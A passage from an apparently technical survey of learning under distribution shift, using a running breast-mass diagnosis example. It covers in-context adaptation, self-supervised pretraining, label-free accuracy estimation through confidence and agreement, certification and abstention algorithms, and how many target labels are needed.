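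Genewein and colleagues tested this on sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones jumped at unannounced times. Predicting such a sequence requires a judgement about how much of the past still applies. Suppose 90 of the first 100 masses are irregular and the next ten are all regular. A standard estimate of the share is

(irregular masses + ½) / (all masses + 1).

It gives 82% when applied to all 110 masses and 5% when applied only to the last ten. A good predictor has to combine such estimates, and the right combination depends on how often jumps occur.

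Exact Bayesian algorithms are known for two of the study's jump patterns. The researchers trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network (networks that update an internal memory at each step) on sequences with these patterns. In its best training run, each kind of network predicted almost as well as the exact algorithm, except that the simplest recurrent network fell slightly short on one pattern. When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them.

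The networks had learned a model of shift from data, but they could still fail when the data changed in a way they had not seen in training. Among networks trained on one of the patterns, those that most closely matched the exact algorithm for that pattern seemed the least robust when the jumps followed another. Predictions also became worse on sequences much longer than those in training.

### Inferring the environment from context

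In-context learning means adapting to earlier items in the input while the model's weights stay fixed. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, use it for domain generalisation. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), has three steps:

1. Draw a sequence of labelled examples from one training environment.
2. Train a transformer to predict each label from its own input and all earlier inputs in the sequence, without the earlier labels. Repeat with other environments.
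3. In a new environment, supply the unlabelled inputs one by one, and let each prediction draw on the inputs before it.

This resembles marginal transfer learning, but those earlier methods typically average over the unlabelled sample, whereas a transformer can select individual examples from it. When Gupta and colleagues gave their model a handwritten "2" lying on its side, it relied mainly on other altered 2s in the context.

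In their theory, the best ICRM predictor with no context is the same as the pooled one. As the context grows, its loss approaches that of a predictor that is given the environment, provided that the context reveals what matters about the environment for the current input. If the ambiguous looped character from earlier is a "2" for half of all writers and an "a" for the other half, the loss on it is 1 bit without context and may fall to zero with enough of the writer's other characters. Under covariate shift, context brings no such gain, as was also true of marginal transfer learning.

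Gupta and colleagues analyse environments unlike those in training, using two classes that each follow a bell curve. Unlabelled inputs cannot show which cluster has which label, so they pair every training environment with a mirror image in which the labels are swapped. An in-context algorithm can make the best possible predictions in a new environment if that environment is closer to a real training environment than to any mirror image.

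The earlier example of benign and malignant masses rotating around the origin shows what this requires. Suppose the clusters are round, equally large and equally common, and the starting position is the only training environment. The algorithm labels the clusters correctly after a turn of 80 degrees, because they are still closer to their original positions than to the swapped ones. After 100 degrees they are closer to the swapped positions, so it labels the benign masses malignant and the malignant masses benign. Gradual self-training avoided this error by using data from the months in between.

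The table gives average accuracy in new environments. For the last column, the training sequences mixed examples from all environments, so the network could not learn to recognise individual environments from the context.

| Data | Pooling | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed training, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
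| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted photographs (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The handwriting results are as expected if the network infers the environment. ICRM beats pooling only with context, 25 characters of context give most of the gain, and mixed training removes most of that gain. Adaptive risk minimisation, which summarises the batch, reached 84.6% with 100 characters.

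On the tumour images and corrupted photographs, the network does not seem to improve by identifying the environment. Almost all of the improvement remains without context at test time, and it persists with mixed training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The architecture alone does not explain the gain, because the same transformer trained without context did worse than ordinary pooling on both data sets. Eastwood and colleagues raised the pooled result for tumours to about 90% with better tuning, so the 23-point lead probably overstates the method's advantage.

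ICRM needs no labels in the new environment, but it still uses labels from the training environments to learn how context should affect a prediction. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model could use context to adopt a harmful spurious correlation that predicts well in one environment.

### Self-supervised and supervised features

Pretraining without labels can supply features for a classifier trained later. Self-supervised methods for images typically make two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to represent both versions similarly. In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared three such methods with four kinds of autoencoder and with ordinary supervised training.

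One of their data sets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the source data, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with an aeroplane, but in the target data the pairing is random. A supervised network can label every source image correctly from the digit alone, so training doesn't require it to learn anything about the photograph, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct both halves.

Shi and colleagues trained each network on source images and then froze it. They fitted a linear classifier to its features twice, once with labelled source images and once with labelled images from the target distribution. The table gives accuracy on target images, which for the satellite images in FMoW is the accuracy in the worst group.

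| Features | Labels for the final classifier | Photographs beside digits | Tumours (Camelyon17) | Satellite images (FMoW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | Target | 86.1% | 89.8% | 29.6% |
| Self-supervised | Source | 51.3% | 81.0% | 22.3% |
| Autoencoder | Target | 79.9% | 86.9% | 22.8% |
| Autoencoder | Source | 50.6% | 55.2% | 15.5% |
| Supervised | Target | 51.5% | 86.8% | 35.6% |
| Supervised | Source | 50.7% | 79.4% | 28.7% |

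Shi and colleagues emphasise the results with target labels, where the unsupervised features do much better on the photographs. But with source labels, all three kinds of feature give about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The unsupervised features still contained the information about cars and aeroplanes, but nothing in the source labels favoured it over the digit. As in the outline and brightness worlds, only target labels could show which feature mattered. Useful features can still reduce the number of target labels needed, since a linear classifier has far fewer parameters to fit than a whole network.

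The difference is smaller and less consistent on the realistic data sets. Self-supervised features led by 3 points on tumours, but supervised features led by 6 points on satellite images. Shi and colleagues also report that, on the satellite images, accuracy fell by 37.7 points between source and target for the supervised network and by 9.1 points for the self-supervised ones. However, source accuracy was 73.3% for the supervised network and only 38.7% for the self-supervised ones, so theirs had much less room to fall.

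Unsupervised features had a clearer advantage when the source data were more misleading. In one version of the tumour data, the experimenters selected source images so that the hospital an image came from determined its label. When the final classifier was trained with target labels, autoencoders reached 83.1%, self-supervised methods 80.9% and supervised training 73.4%.

### Pretraining on several domains

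Researchers can also use pretraining on images from several domains to try to make a network less sensitive to differences between those domains. In *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pretrain a network on unlabelled images whose domains are known, then fine-tune it on labelled images. Neither stage includes images from the test domains.

The DARLING method modifies contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell one image from others. If the network has to distinguish a sketch of a dog from a photograph of a car, it can succeed using style alone, without learning anything about dogs. DARLING therefore favours comparisons between images from the same domain or similar ones, where style is less helpful.

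The researchers pretrained on paintings, photographs and sketches from the DomainNet collection and tested on clip art, infographics and quick drawings. The table gives the average accuracy over the three test domains. SimCLR is a standard contrastive method that does not use the domain record.

| Share of labels used in fine-tuning | No pretraining | SimCLR | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
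| 5% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| 100% | 31.9% | 42.3% | 46.2% |

Pretraining itself accounts for most of the gain, and knowing the domains adds at most 4 points. One pretraining method, BYOL, which learns without contrasting different images, did about as well as no pretraining, although it was the best self-supervised method on satellite images in Shi and colleagues' experiments. No pretraining is an easy baseline to beat, but Zhang and colleagues report that DARLING also matched or beat a stronger one, supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs.

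### Realistic shifts

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested whether such gains carry over to practical problems. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets, making each 3 to 13 times larger. The tasks include recognising animals in photographs from automatic cameras, predicting the properties of molecules and detecting abusive comments. Depending on the task, the unlabelled data came from the source domains, the target domains or additional ones. For the animal task, for example, they added 819,120 photographs from 3,215 additional cameras.

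The study compared methods that align features across domains, methods that train on pseudo-labels, and methods that pretrain on a self-supervised task. Many did no better than ordinary supervised training without the unlabelled data. The only clear successes were on the tumour and satellite images. On the text data sets, further pretraining of a language model on unlabelled text from the task did not help, although it had helped in earlier work on other text.

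The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, altering training images in ways that should not change their labels. The designer's choice of alterations is itself a model of the shift. For example, a designer who varies the colours of tissue images assumes that colour differences between hospitals do not affect the diagnosis. Part of what looked like learning from unlabelled data may therefore have come from the designer's assumptions. Sagawa and colleagues note that augmentation techniques are less developed for text and molecules, where a small edit can change the meaning or the chemistry.

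These studies show that a large supply of unlabelled data from the right domains is not enough by itself. They date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks far smaller than current ones, so they do not establish what pretraining can achieve at today's scale.

### Learned structure or broad coverage

Large pretrained models often do well on benchmarks for distribution shift, and there are two competing explanations. The models may have learned how data change, for example that an animal keeps its shape when a photograph becomes a drawing. Or the training data may be so broad that the test is no longer out of distribution. If one image in a thousand is a sketch, a collection of 400 million images contains 400,000 sketches, so testing on sketches does not measure extrapolation. The 2025 study *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* raised this concern about CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images.

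Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more informative experiment would remove everything that resembles the test data from the pretraining set, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by pretraining on images that included no clip art, infographics or quick drawings. Accuracy still rose from 31.9% to 46.2%, so pretraining can help without examples of the test styles. However, the pretraining images did include sketches, which resemble quick drawings because both are line drawings.

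Artificial data allow a stricter test because the experimenters know exactly what training contained. The networks of Genewein and colleagues handled new sequences with combinations of frequencies and jump times that were absent from training. They did more than memorise, but their success depended on the jumps following a familiar pattern. Coverage alone does not explain the handwriting results either. Pooling used the same training writers as ICRM and remained at 79.3%, while ICRM reached 87.8% once it had context from the new writer. The new writers still came from the same collection as the training writers, so ICRM did not have to handle an entirely new kind of variation.

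The evidence therefore supports a combination of the two explanations. A model can learn to handle new instances of a familiar kind of change, and broad data make more kinds familiar. In the mixture bound, each added environment adds a law to the mixture or increases the weight of an existing one. A kind of change that never occurs in training has little or no weight, so the bound allows a large loss when it first appears.

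Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, still describe it as challenging for a trained language model to extrapolate beyond the range of its training data. To improve extrapolation, they add learned variation to the numerical representation of the text during training. They tested this on an artificial language where each word depends mainly on the one before, training on 500 short sequences and measuring errors on unseen word pairs. Learned variation gave smaller errors than random word-level edits, but the advantage shrank as the vocabulary grew from 50 to 800 words. A network can only estimate the likelihood of an unseen pair from its similarity to familiar ones, and Cen and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary made those similarities less informative.

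They also trained three kinds of transformer, including Qwen3, on a small set of Wikipedia text and tested them on data that included stories, computer code and German. They report significant gains over earlier methods on text from outside the training domain. Whether these tests count as out of distribution depends on the training data. German is new to a model trained only on English articles, but if a model has already learned from large amounts of German on the web, its score on German text would measure the coverage of its training data rather than generalisation. Someone who does not know what the training data contained cannot tell which of these the score measures.

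### Labels hidden in captions and text

Much large-scale pretraining is only loosely unsupervised. If a web page shows a breast scan above the caption "malignant mass with spiky outline", the diagnosis is in the data even though nobody put it there to train a classifier. In Hutter's terms, the sequence contains y as well as x, so the mixture bound covers such labels. Ordinary text contains similar pairs. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a language model can complete "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-" because the text contains both the questions and the answers.

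Text also describes causes. A manual might explain that a scan's brightness depends on the scanner's settings, and a medical textbook might explain why malignant masses tend to have irregular outlines. Together, these passages give a reason to think that malignancy is tied to outline rather than brightness, which no number of unlabelled scans could provide. A model trained on both the text and the scans could handle a new scanner better than one trained on scans alone, but it would be relying on knowledge that people had written down.

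The robustness of a model trained on captions is therefore not evidence about what an algorithm can learn from P(x) alone. A fair comparison would be to train the same network on the same images with and without their captions. Captions and textbooks are also limited to what their authors knew. If a hospital changed its criteria for malignancy last month, older text will describe the old criteria. Adding the hospital's new guidelines to the model's context could correct this, but the guidelines would also be information about P(y | x).

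## Checking the result without labels

Whatever method a hospital chooses, it has to decide whether to trust the predictions before it has any diagnoses of its own. It can test the method on older, labelled environments and look for warning signs in its own unlabelled scans.

### Rehearsing the shift

In a rehearsal, a team hides the diagnoses of some labelled hospitals, applies the method exactly as it would at the target, and compares the predictions with the hidden diagnoses. The team has to hold out whole hospitals, because a random sample of scans from every hospital only tests whether the model works on more scans from hospitals it was trained on.

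Suppose 90% of masses are malignant at five referral centres and 10% at five screening clinics, and each hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its images. A model that identifies the scanner and predicts that hospital's more common diagnosis is right for 90% of randomly held-out scans. At an eleventh hospital with a new scanner, the mark doesn't help the model predict the diagnosis, so its accuracy is 50% if the two classes are equally common there.

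When the shift happens over time, the held-out data should come from a later period. With forty months of scans, a team could train on months 1 to 28, choose settings on months 29 to 34 and test on months 35 to 40. If it shuffled the months instead, the model would train on scans from before and after each test scan, and the test would measure interpolation. If diagnoses take three months to arrive, a three-month gap before each test block reproduces the delay in deployment.

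A team needs to choose settings on environments that are separate from the final test. If it tries 20 equally good settings and measures the accuracy of each with a standard error of 2 points, the best-scoring one will look about 3.7 points better than it is. The distortion can be much larger when the right setting depends on the shift, as it did for IRM on the coloured digits. Tuning on other hospitals may miss the best setting, as it did for γ in MIR and VIR, but it uses only information that the team will have in practice.

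The number of test hospitals limits how precisely average accuracy across hospitals can be estimated, even with thousands of scans from each. If accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average over nine hospitals has a standard error of 2 points. The next hospital could still easily be 6 points below that average, or further if it differs in some new way.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

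The target's own scans can show whether the target is unusual. The formulas for covariate shift and label shift can estimate accuracy from unlabelled scans, if their respective assumptions hold. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most such estimators assume P(y | x) is unchanged, and considers the harder case in which the population changes and the data also become corrupted.

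Garg and colleagues proposed a simpler estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Give every input a score, such as the highest probability that the model assigns to any class.
2. On held-back labelled source data, find the threshold at which the share of inputs scoring below it equals the model's error rate.
3. Take the share of unlabelled target inputs below that threshold as the estimated target error.

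Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of source scans, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 20% of source scans. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 35% of target scans, ATC estimates an error rate of 35%. This estimate is correct only if the two shares stay equal when the environment changes, but the scans below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. On a range of image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

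ATC fails when a model stays confident while its accuracy falls. For example, a network might classify the coloured digits by colour alone and be more confident when the colour is vivid. The test environment contains the same shades in the same proportions, so ATC would still predict the training accuracy of about 85%, while the true accuracy would be 10%.

Adaptation can make ATC overestimate accuracy too. In the ageing-scanner example, the original model classified every source mass correctly with 88% confidence, so the threshold can be no higher than 88%. After entropy minimisation moved the boundary to −5, the model classified every mass as malignant with at least 98% confidence. Every mass is then above the threshold, so ATC would estimate 100% accuracy, although the model is wrong half the time.

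### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another clue is how often separately trained networks agree. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the finding that two networks trained the same way from different random starts agree on source data about as often as each is right. Under shift, the two rates often no longer match.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to correct for this. Earlier research had shown that, on many benchmarks, networks with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, and that the points lie close to a straight line. The line appears after transforming both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. Fitting it takes target labels, but Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks usually follows nearly the same line. Their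 method therefore needs no target labels:

1. Collect several networks, or save copies of one network at different stages of its training.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Fit Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Put each network's source accuracy into the same formula to predict its target accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.1, they found a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 90% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so the formula gives 0.89, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

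The table gives the average error of each of the three estimators in percentage points. The agreement-line column is for a refined version that also uses each network's agreement with the others on the target data. R² measures how closely the agreement points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Data | R² of the agreement line | Error of the agreement line | Error of ATC | Error of raw agreement |
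|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| New ImageNet photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

A user can calculate R² without labels, and a low value is a useful warning. The estimates were poor for tumours and wildlife, where the points did not follow a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adds SearchQA to the data sets on which the accuracies do not lie on a line.

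A high R² is weaker evidence that the estimate is right. Suppose every network in a collection predicts the label from colour, apart from random errors. Reversing the relation between colour and label changes none of their predictions, so each pair agrees as often as before. The points therefore lie exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 0, and the method predicts no loss of accuracy. Baek and colleagues do not claim that their pattern is universal, and they found matching lines for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier.

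*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises estimators that rely only on evidence from the model under evaluation. It adds evidence from a foundation model, a large pretrained model meant for many tasks. A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### Three predictors with independent errors

If predictors make mistakes independently of one another, their agreement can determine their accuracy without labels from any environment. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) prove a general result of this kind in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*.

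Let three predictors have accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Assume that each is equally accurate on malignant and benign masses, and that their errors are independent given the diagnosis. If predictors i and j agree on a share A_ij of masses, and c_i = 2p_i − 1, the earlier formula for shape and colour becomes

2A_ij − 1 = c_i c_j.

Two predictors gave one equation with two unknowns, but three predictors give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second predictors agree on 74% of masses, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then

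c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32, c₂c₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.4, and the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%.

A single diagnosis can nearly rule out this mirror image, which unlabelled scans cannot do. The probability that all three predictors are right on a mass is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 in the first case and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 in the second. A diagnosis that confirms a unanimous prediction of a mass therefore favours the first case by 84 to 1.

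With 1,000 unlabelled scans, the standard error of the 90% estimate is about 2.5 points. A random sample of about 140 diagnosed masses would give the same precision.

Steinhardt and Liang's method allows a predictor to be more accurate on one class than on the other. With two classes and three predictors, there are seven unknowns: the malignant share and two accuracy rates for each predictor. The predictors can give eight combinations of answers, and the frequencies of these combinations supply seven equations because they must sum to 1. The method extends to more classes, and to losses such as cross-entropy if the model adds up evidence from three parts of the input that are independent given the label. In practice, the number of inputs needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes but does not depend on the size of the model. The target can be very different from the source.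 Unlabelled data cannot show that two labels have swapped meanings, so Steinhardt and Liang calculate the lowest risk over all ways of matching labels to classes, which they call the optimistic risk.

Independence is hard to ensure when the predictors learned from the same source. Suppose that all three follow brightness on half of the target masses, and err independently on the other half, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their agreement rates rise to 87%, 83% and 81%. The formula gives the accuracies in the top row, regardless of how often brightness gives the right answer.

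| | First predictor | Second predictor | Third predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from agreement | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Truth if brightness is right 90% of the time | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Truth if brightness is right 50% of the time | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Truth if brightness is right 10% of the time | 50% | 45% | 40% |

A fourth predictor makes independence partly testable, since four independent predictors would satisfy

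(2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1) = (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1).

But if all four predictors are equally accurate and rely equally on the same feature, every pair agrees equally often and the equation still holds. Steinhardt and Liang relax the independence assumption by allowing subtypes within a class, such as different ways of writing a 4. Errors then need to be independent only within each subtype, but each predictor's output must be detailed enough to tell the subtypes apart. It would probably be safer to build the predictors from different measurements, such as a scan, a blood test and the patient's history.

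### Certifying a predictor or declining

These estimators return a number even when their assumptions fail. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead let an algorithm decline. It receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and either accepts and outputs a predictor or rejects the target altogether. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

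- Soundness: if it accepts, the predictor's target error is at most a chosen ε.
- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The guarantee holds for any target inputs, but it depends on an assumption about the labels, which in the basic version is that a single rule from a known class labels both source and target data without error.

Suppose a mass is malignant exactly when some reading exceeds an unknown cut-off, which is the same at both hospitals. At the source, the highest benign reading is 4.9 and the lowest malignant one is 5.1, so the cut-off lies between them. If only 1% of target readings fall in that gap, any cut-off in the gap misclassifies at most 1% of target masses, and the algorithm can certify one. If 30% fall there, it should decline. Readings far above the source range cause no difficulty, because every cut-off in the gap classifies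 a reading of 50 as malignant. In the outline and brightness worlds, two rules fit the source but disagree on every target mass, so an algorithm that considers both has to decline.

The certificate doesn't hold if the rule itself has changed. Suppose the target hospital raises its cut-off from 5 to 7, its readings are distributed as at the source, and 20% of them lie between 5 and 7. Completeness then requires the algorithm to accept, and it mislabels those 20%. A more general version of the guarantee covers such cases by allowing an error of O(λ) + ε, where λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class can achieve. Here λ is 20%. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ, which nobody can measure without target labels.

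For inputs with many measurements, their main technique compares moments, which are averages of products of measurements:

1. Estimate all moments of the target inputs up to degree k, and reject if any differs clearly from its source value.
2. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the source labels and predict from its sign.

This check works for a rule that lies between two polynomials everywhere, if the average squared gap between them is small at the source. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so if enough source and target moments match, its average is also small at the target. The number of moments grows quickly with the degree k. For 100 measurements and degree 4, there are about 4.6 million.

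### Abstaining on individual inputs

Rejecting all of a hospital's scans because a few are strange is wasteful. Selective prediction instead lets the algorithm abstain on individual inputs and predict labels for the rest. In the cut-off example with 30% of readings in the gap, it would abstain on those and classify the other 70%.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, study a version called PQ learning, where P is the source distribution and Q the target distribution. Again, one rule from a known class labels both. With high probability, the algorithm must

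- make a wrong prediction on at most a fraction ε of target inputs, and
- abstain on at most a fraction ε of source inputs.

The fraction of target inputs on which the algorithm abstains is therefore at most ε plus the total variation distance between source and target. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. With ε = 1% and a distance of 30%, the algorithm abstains on at most 31% of target scans. If the distributions do not overlap, it may abstain on everything. The guaranteed error rate is measured over all target inputs, including those on which the algorithm abstains. If it predicts for only 5% of target inputs, a 1% error rate allows one in five of its predictions to be wrong.

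Kalai and Kanade's algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. Then, for each predicted label, 0 or 1, it trains further classifiers to recognise target inputs that look unlike source inputs with the same predicted label. It abstains on the inputs that these classifiers recognise. Kalai and Kanade expect this to be easy to implement with standard classifiers, though the guarantee then depends on how well those classifiers perform.

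Guaranteed versions can take far too long to run. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules, certification takes time exponential in the number of measurements d, while ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about √d. Recent papers have clarified which cases are feasible:

- Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give the first provably efficient algorithms that certify neural networks or decline. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the source inputs are bounded and meet a technical condition. For more general networks, their bound on the running time grows exponentially with the width of the first layer.
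- Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that declining whole targets is no easier than abstaining on single inputs if nothing is known about the source distribution. Both are then probably intractable even for halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off. An efficient algorithm for abstaining exists if the learner can ask for labels of source inputs that it chooses, before it receives any target data.
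- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, assume a known kind of source distribution and repeatedly remove target inputs that are incompatible with it. For rules made of s alternative lists of conditions on d binary measurements, the running time falls from about d^√s to d^O(log² s).

The 2026 filtering method also allows for imperfect rules, at a price. If it may abstain on a fraction η of source inputs, the share of target inputs that it gets wrong is at most

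λ_target + (λ_source + lowest possible source error)/η + ε,

where λ_source and λ_target are the two parts of λ. If all three error terms are 1% and η is 10%, the bound is 21% plus ε. These algorithms are still a long way from certifying a modern image network at a useful error rate.

### A checklist

| Possible failure | Check that can reveal it | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on marks left by the training hospitals' scanners | Hold out whole hospitals | Held-out hospitals have the same scanners |
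| The model suits past months only | Test on a later block | The next change is of a new kind |
| Target scans are harder to read | ATC or the agreement line | The networks stay confident or keep agreeing while wrong |
| Target scans fall where plausible rules disagree | Certification or abstention | The true rule is not in the class the algorithm considers |
| Adaptation has put nearly every mass in one class | Compare predicted class frequencies with the source's | The frequencies really have changed |
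| All predictors share an unstable feature | Add a predictor built from other measurements | It depends on the same feature |
| P(y \| x) has changed but P(x) has not | Target labels | The labelled masses are too few or not a random sample |

No check on unlabelled data can detect the failure in the last row. If pathologists change their criteria while the scans stay the same, ATC, agreement and certification all give the same results as before. Labelled records from earlier years can show how often such changes have happened, but not whether one has happened now.

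It is therefore worth collecting a few target labels whenever the criteria may have changed, the predictors share most of their training data, or two plausible assumptions lead to different treatment. In the brightness example, agreement suggests an accuracy of 94%, but the true accuracy may be 70%. Labelling 50 randomly chosen masses would probably show which figure is closer, because the first predictor would get about 47 right at 94% accuracy and about 35 at 70%, with a standard deviation of about three or less.

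Which masses to label depends on the question. To compare two models, it is most efficient to label masses on which they disagree. Estimating accuracy requires a random sample, so existing biopsies of suspicious masses are unsuitable. Showing that errors are rare takes more labels. If a model makes no errors on 60 random masses, its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 random masses without an error.

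*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many labels a stricter guarantee requires. The classifier may return several labels when unsure, and the set must include the true label in, say, 90% of cases of every class. Coverage averaged over all cases can hide a serious failure. If 5% of masses are malignant, a classifier that always returns only "benign" is right 95% of the time and misses every cancer.

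Returning every label always meets the guarantee but tells the user nothing. Han and colleagues prove that source labels and unlimited target inputs cannot in general determine smaller sets that are still safe, so they use labelled target cases to set a threshold for each class. To guarantee 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled cases per class for two classes, and 79 per class for a hundred. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes require more labelling overall. At a hospital where 5% of masses are malignant, finding 42 malignant ones means diagnosing about 840 randomly chosen masses.

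A single batch of labels also goes out of date. A hospital that diagnoses 20 randomly chosen masses a month would have 60 labels after three months. It would expect 54 correct predictions at 90% accuracy and 42 at 70%, a difference that is usually large enough to notice.
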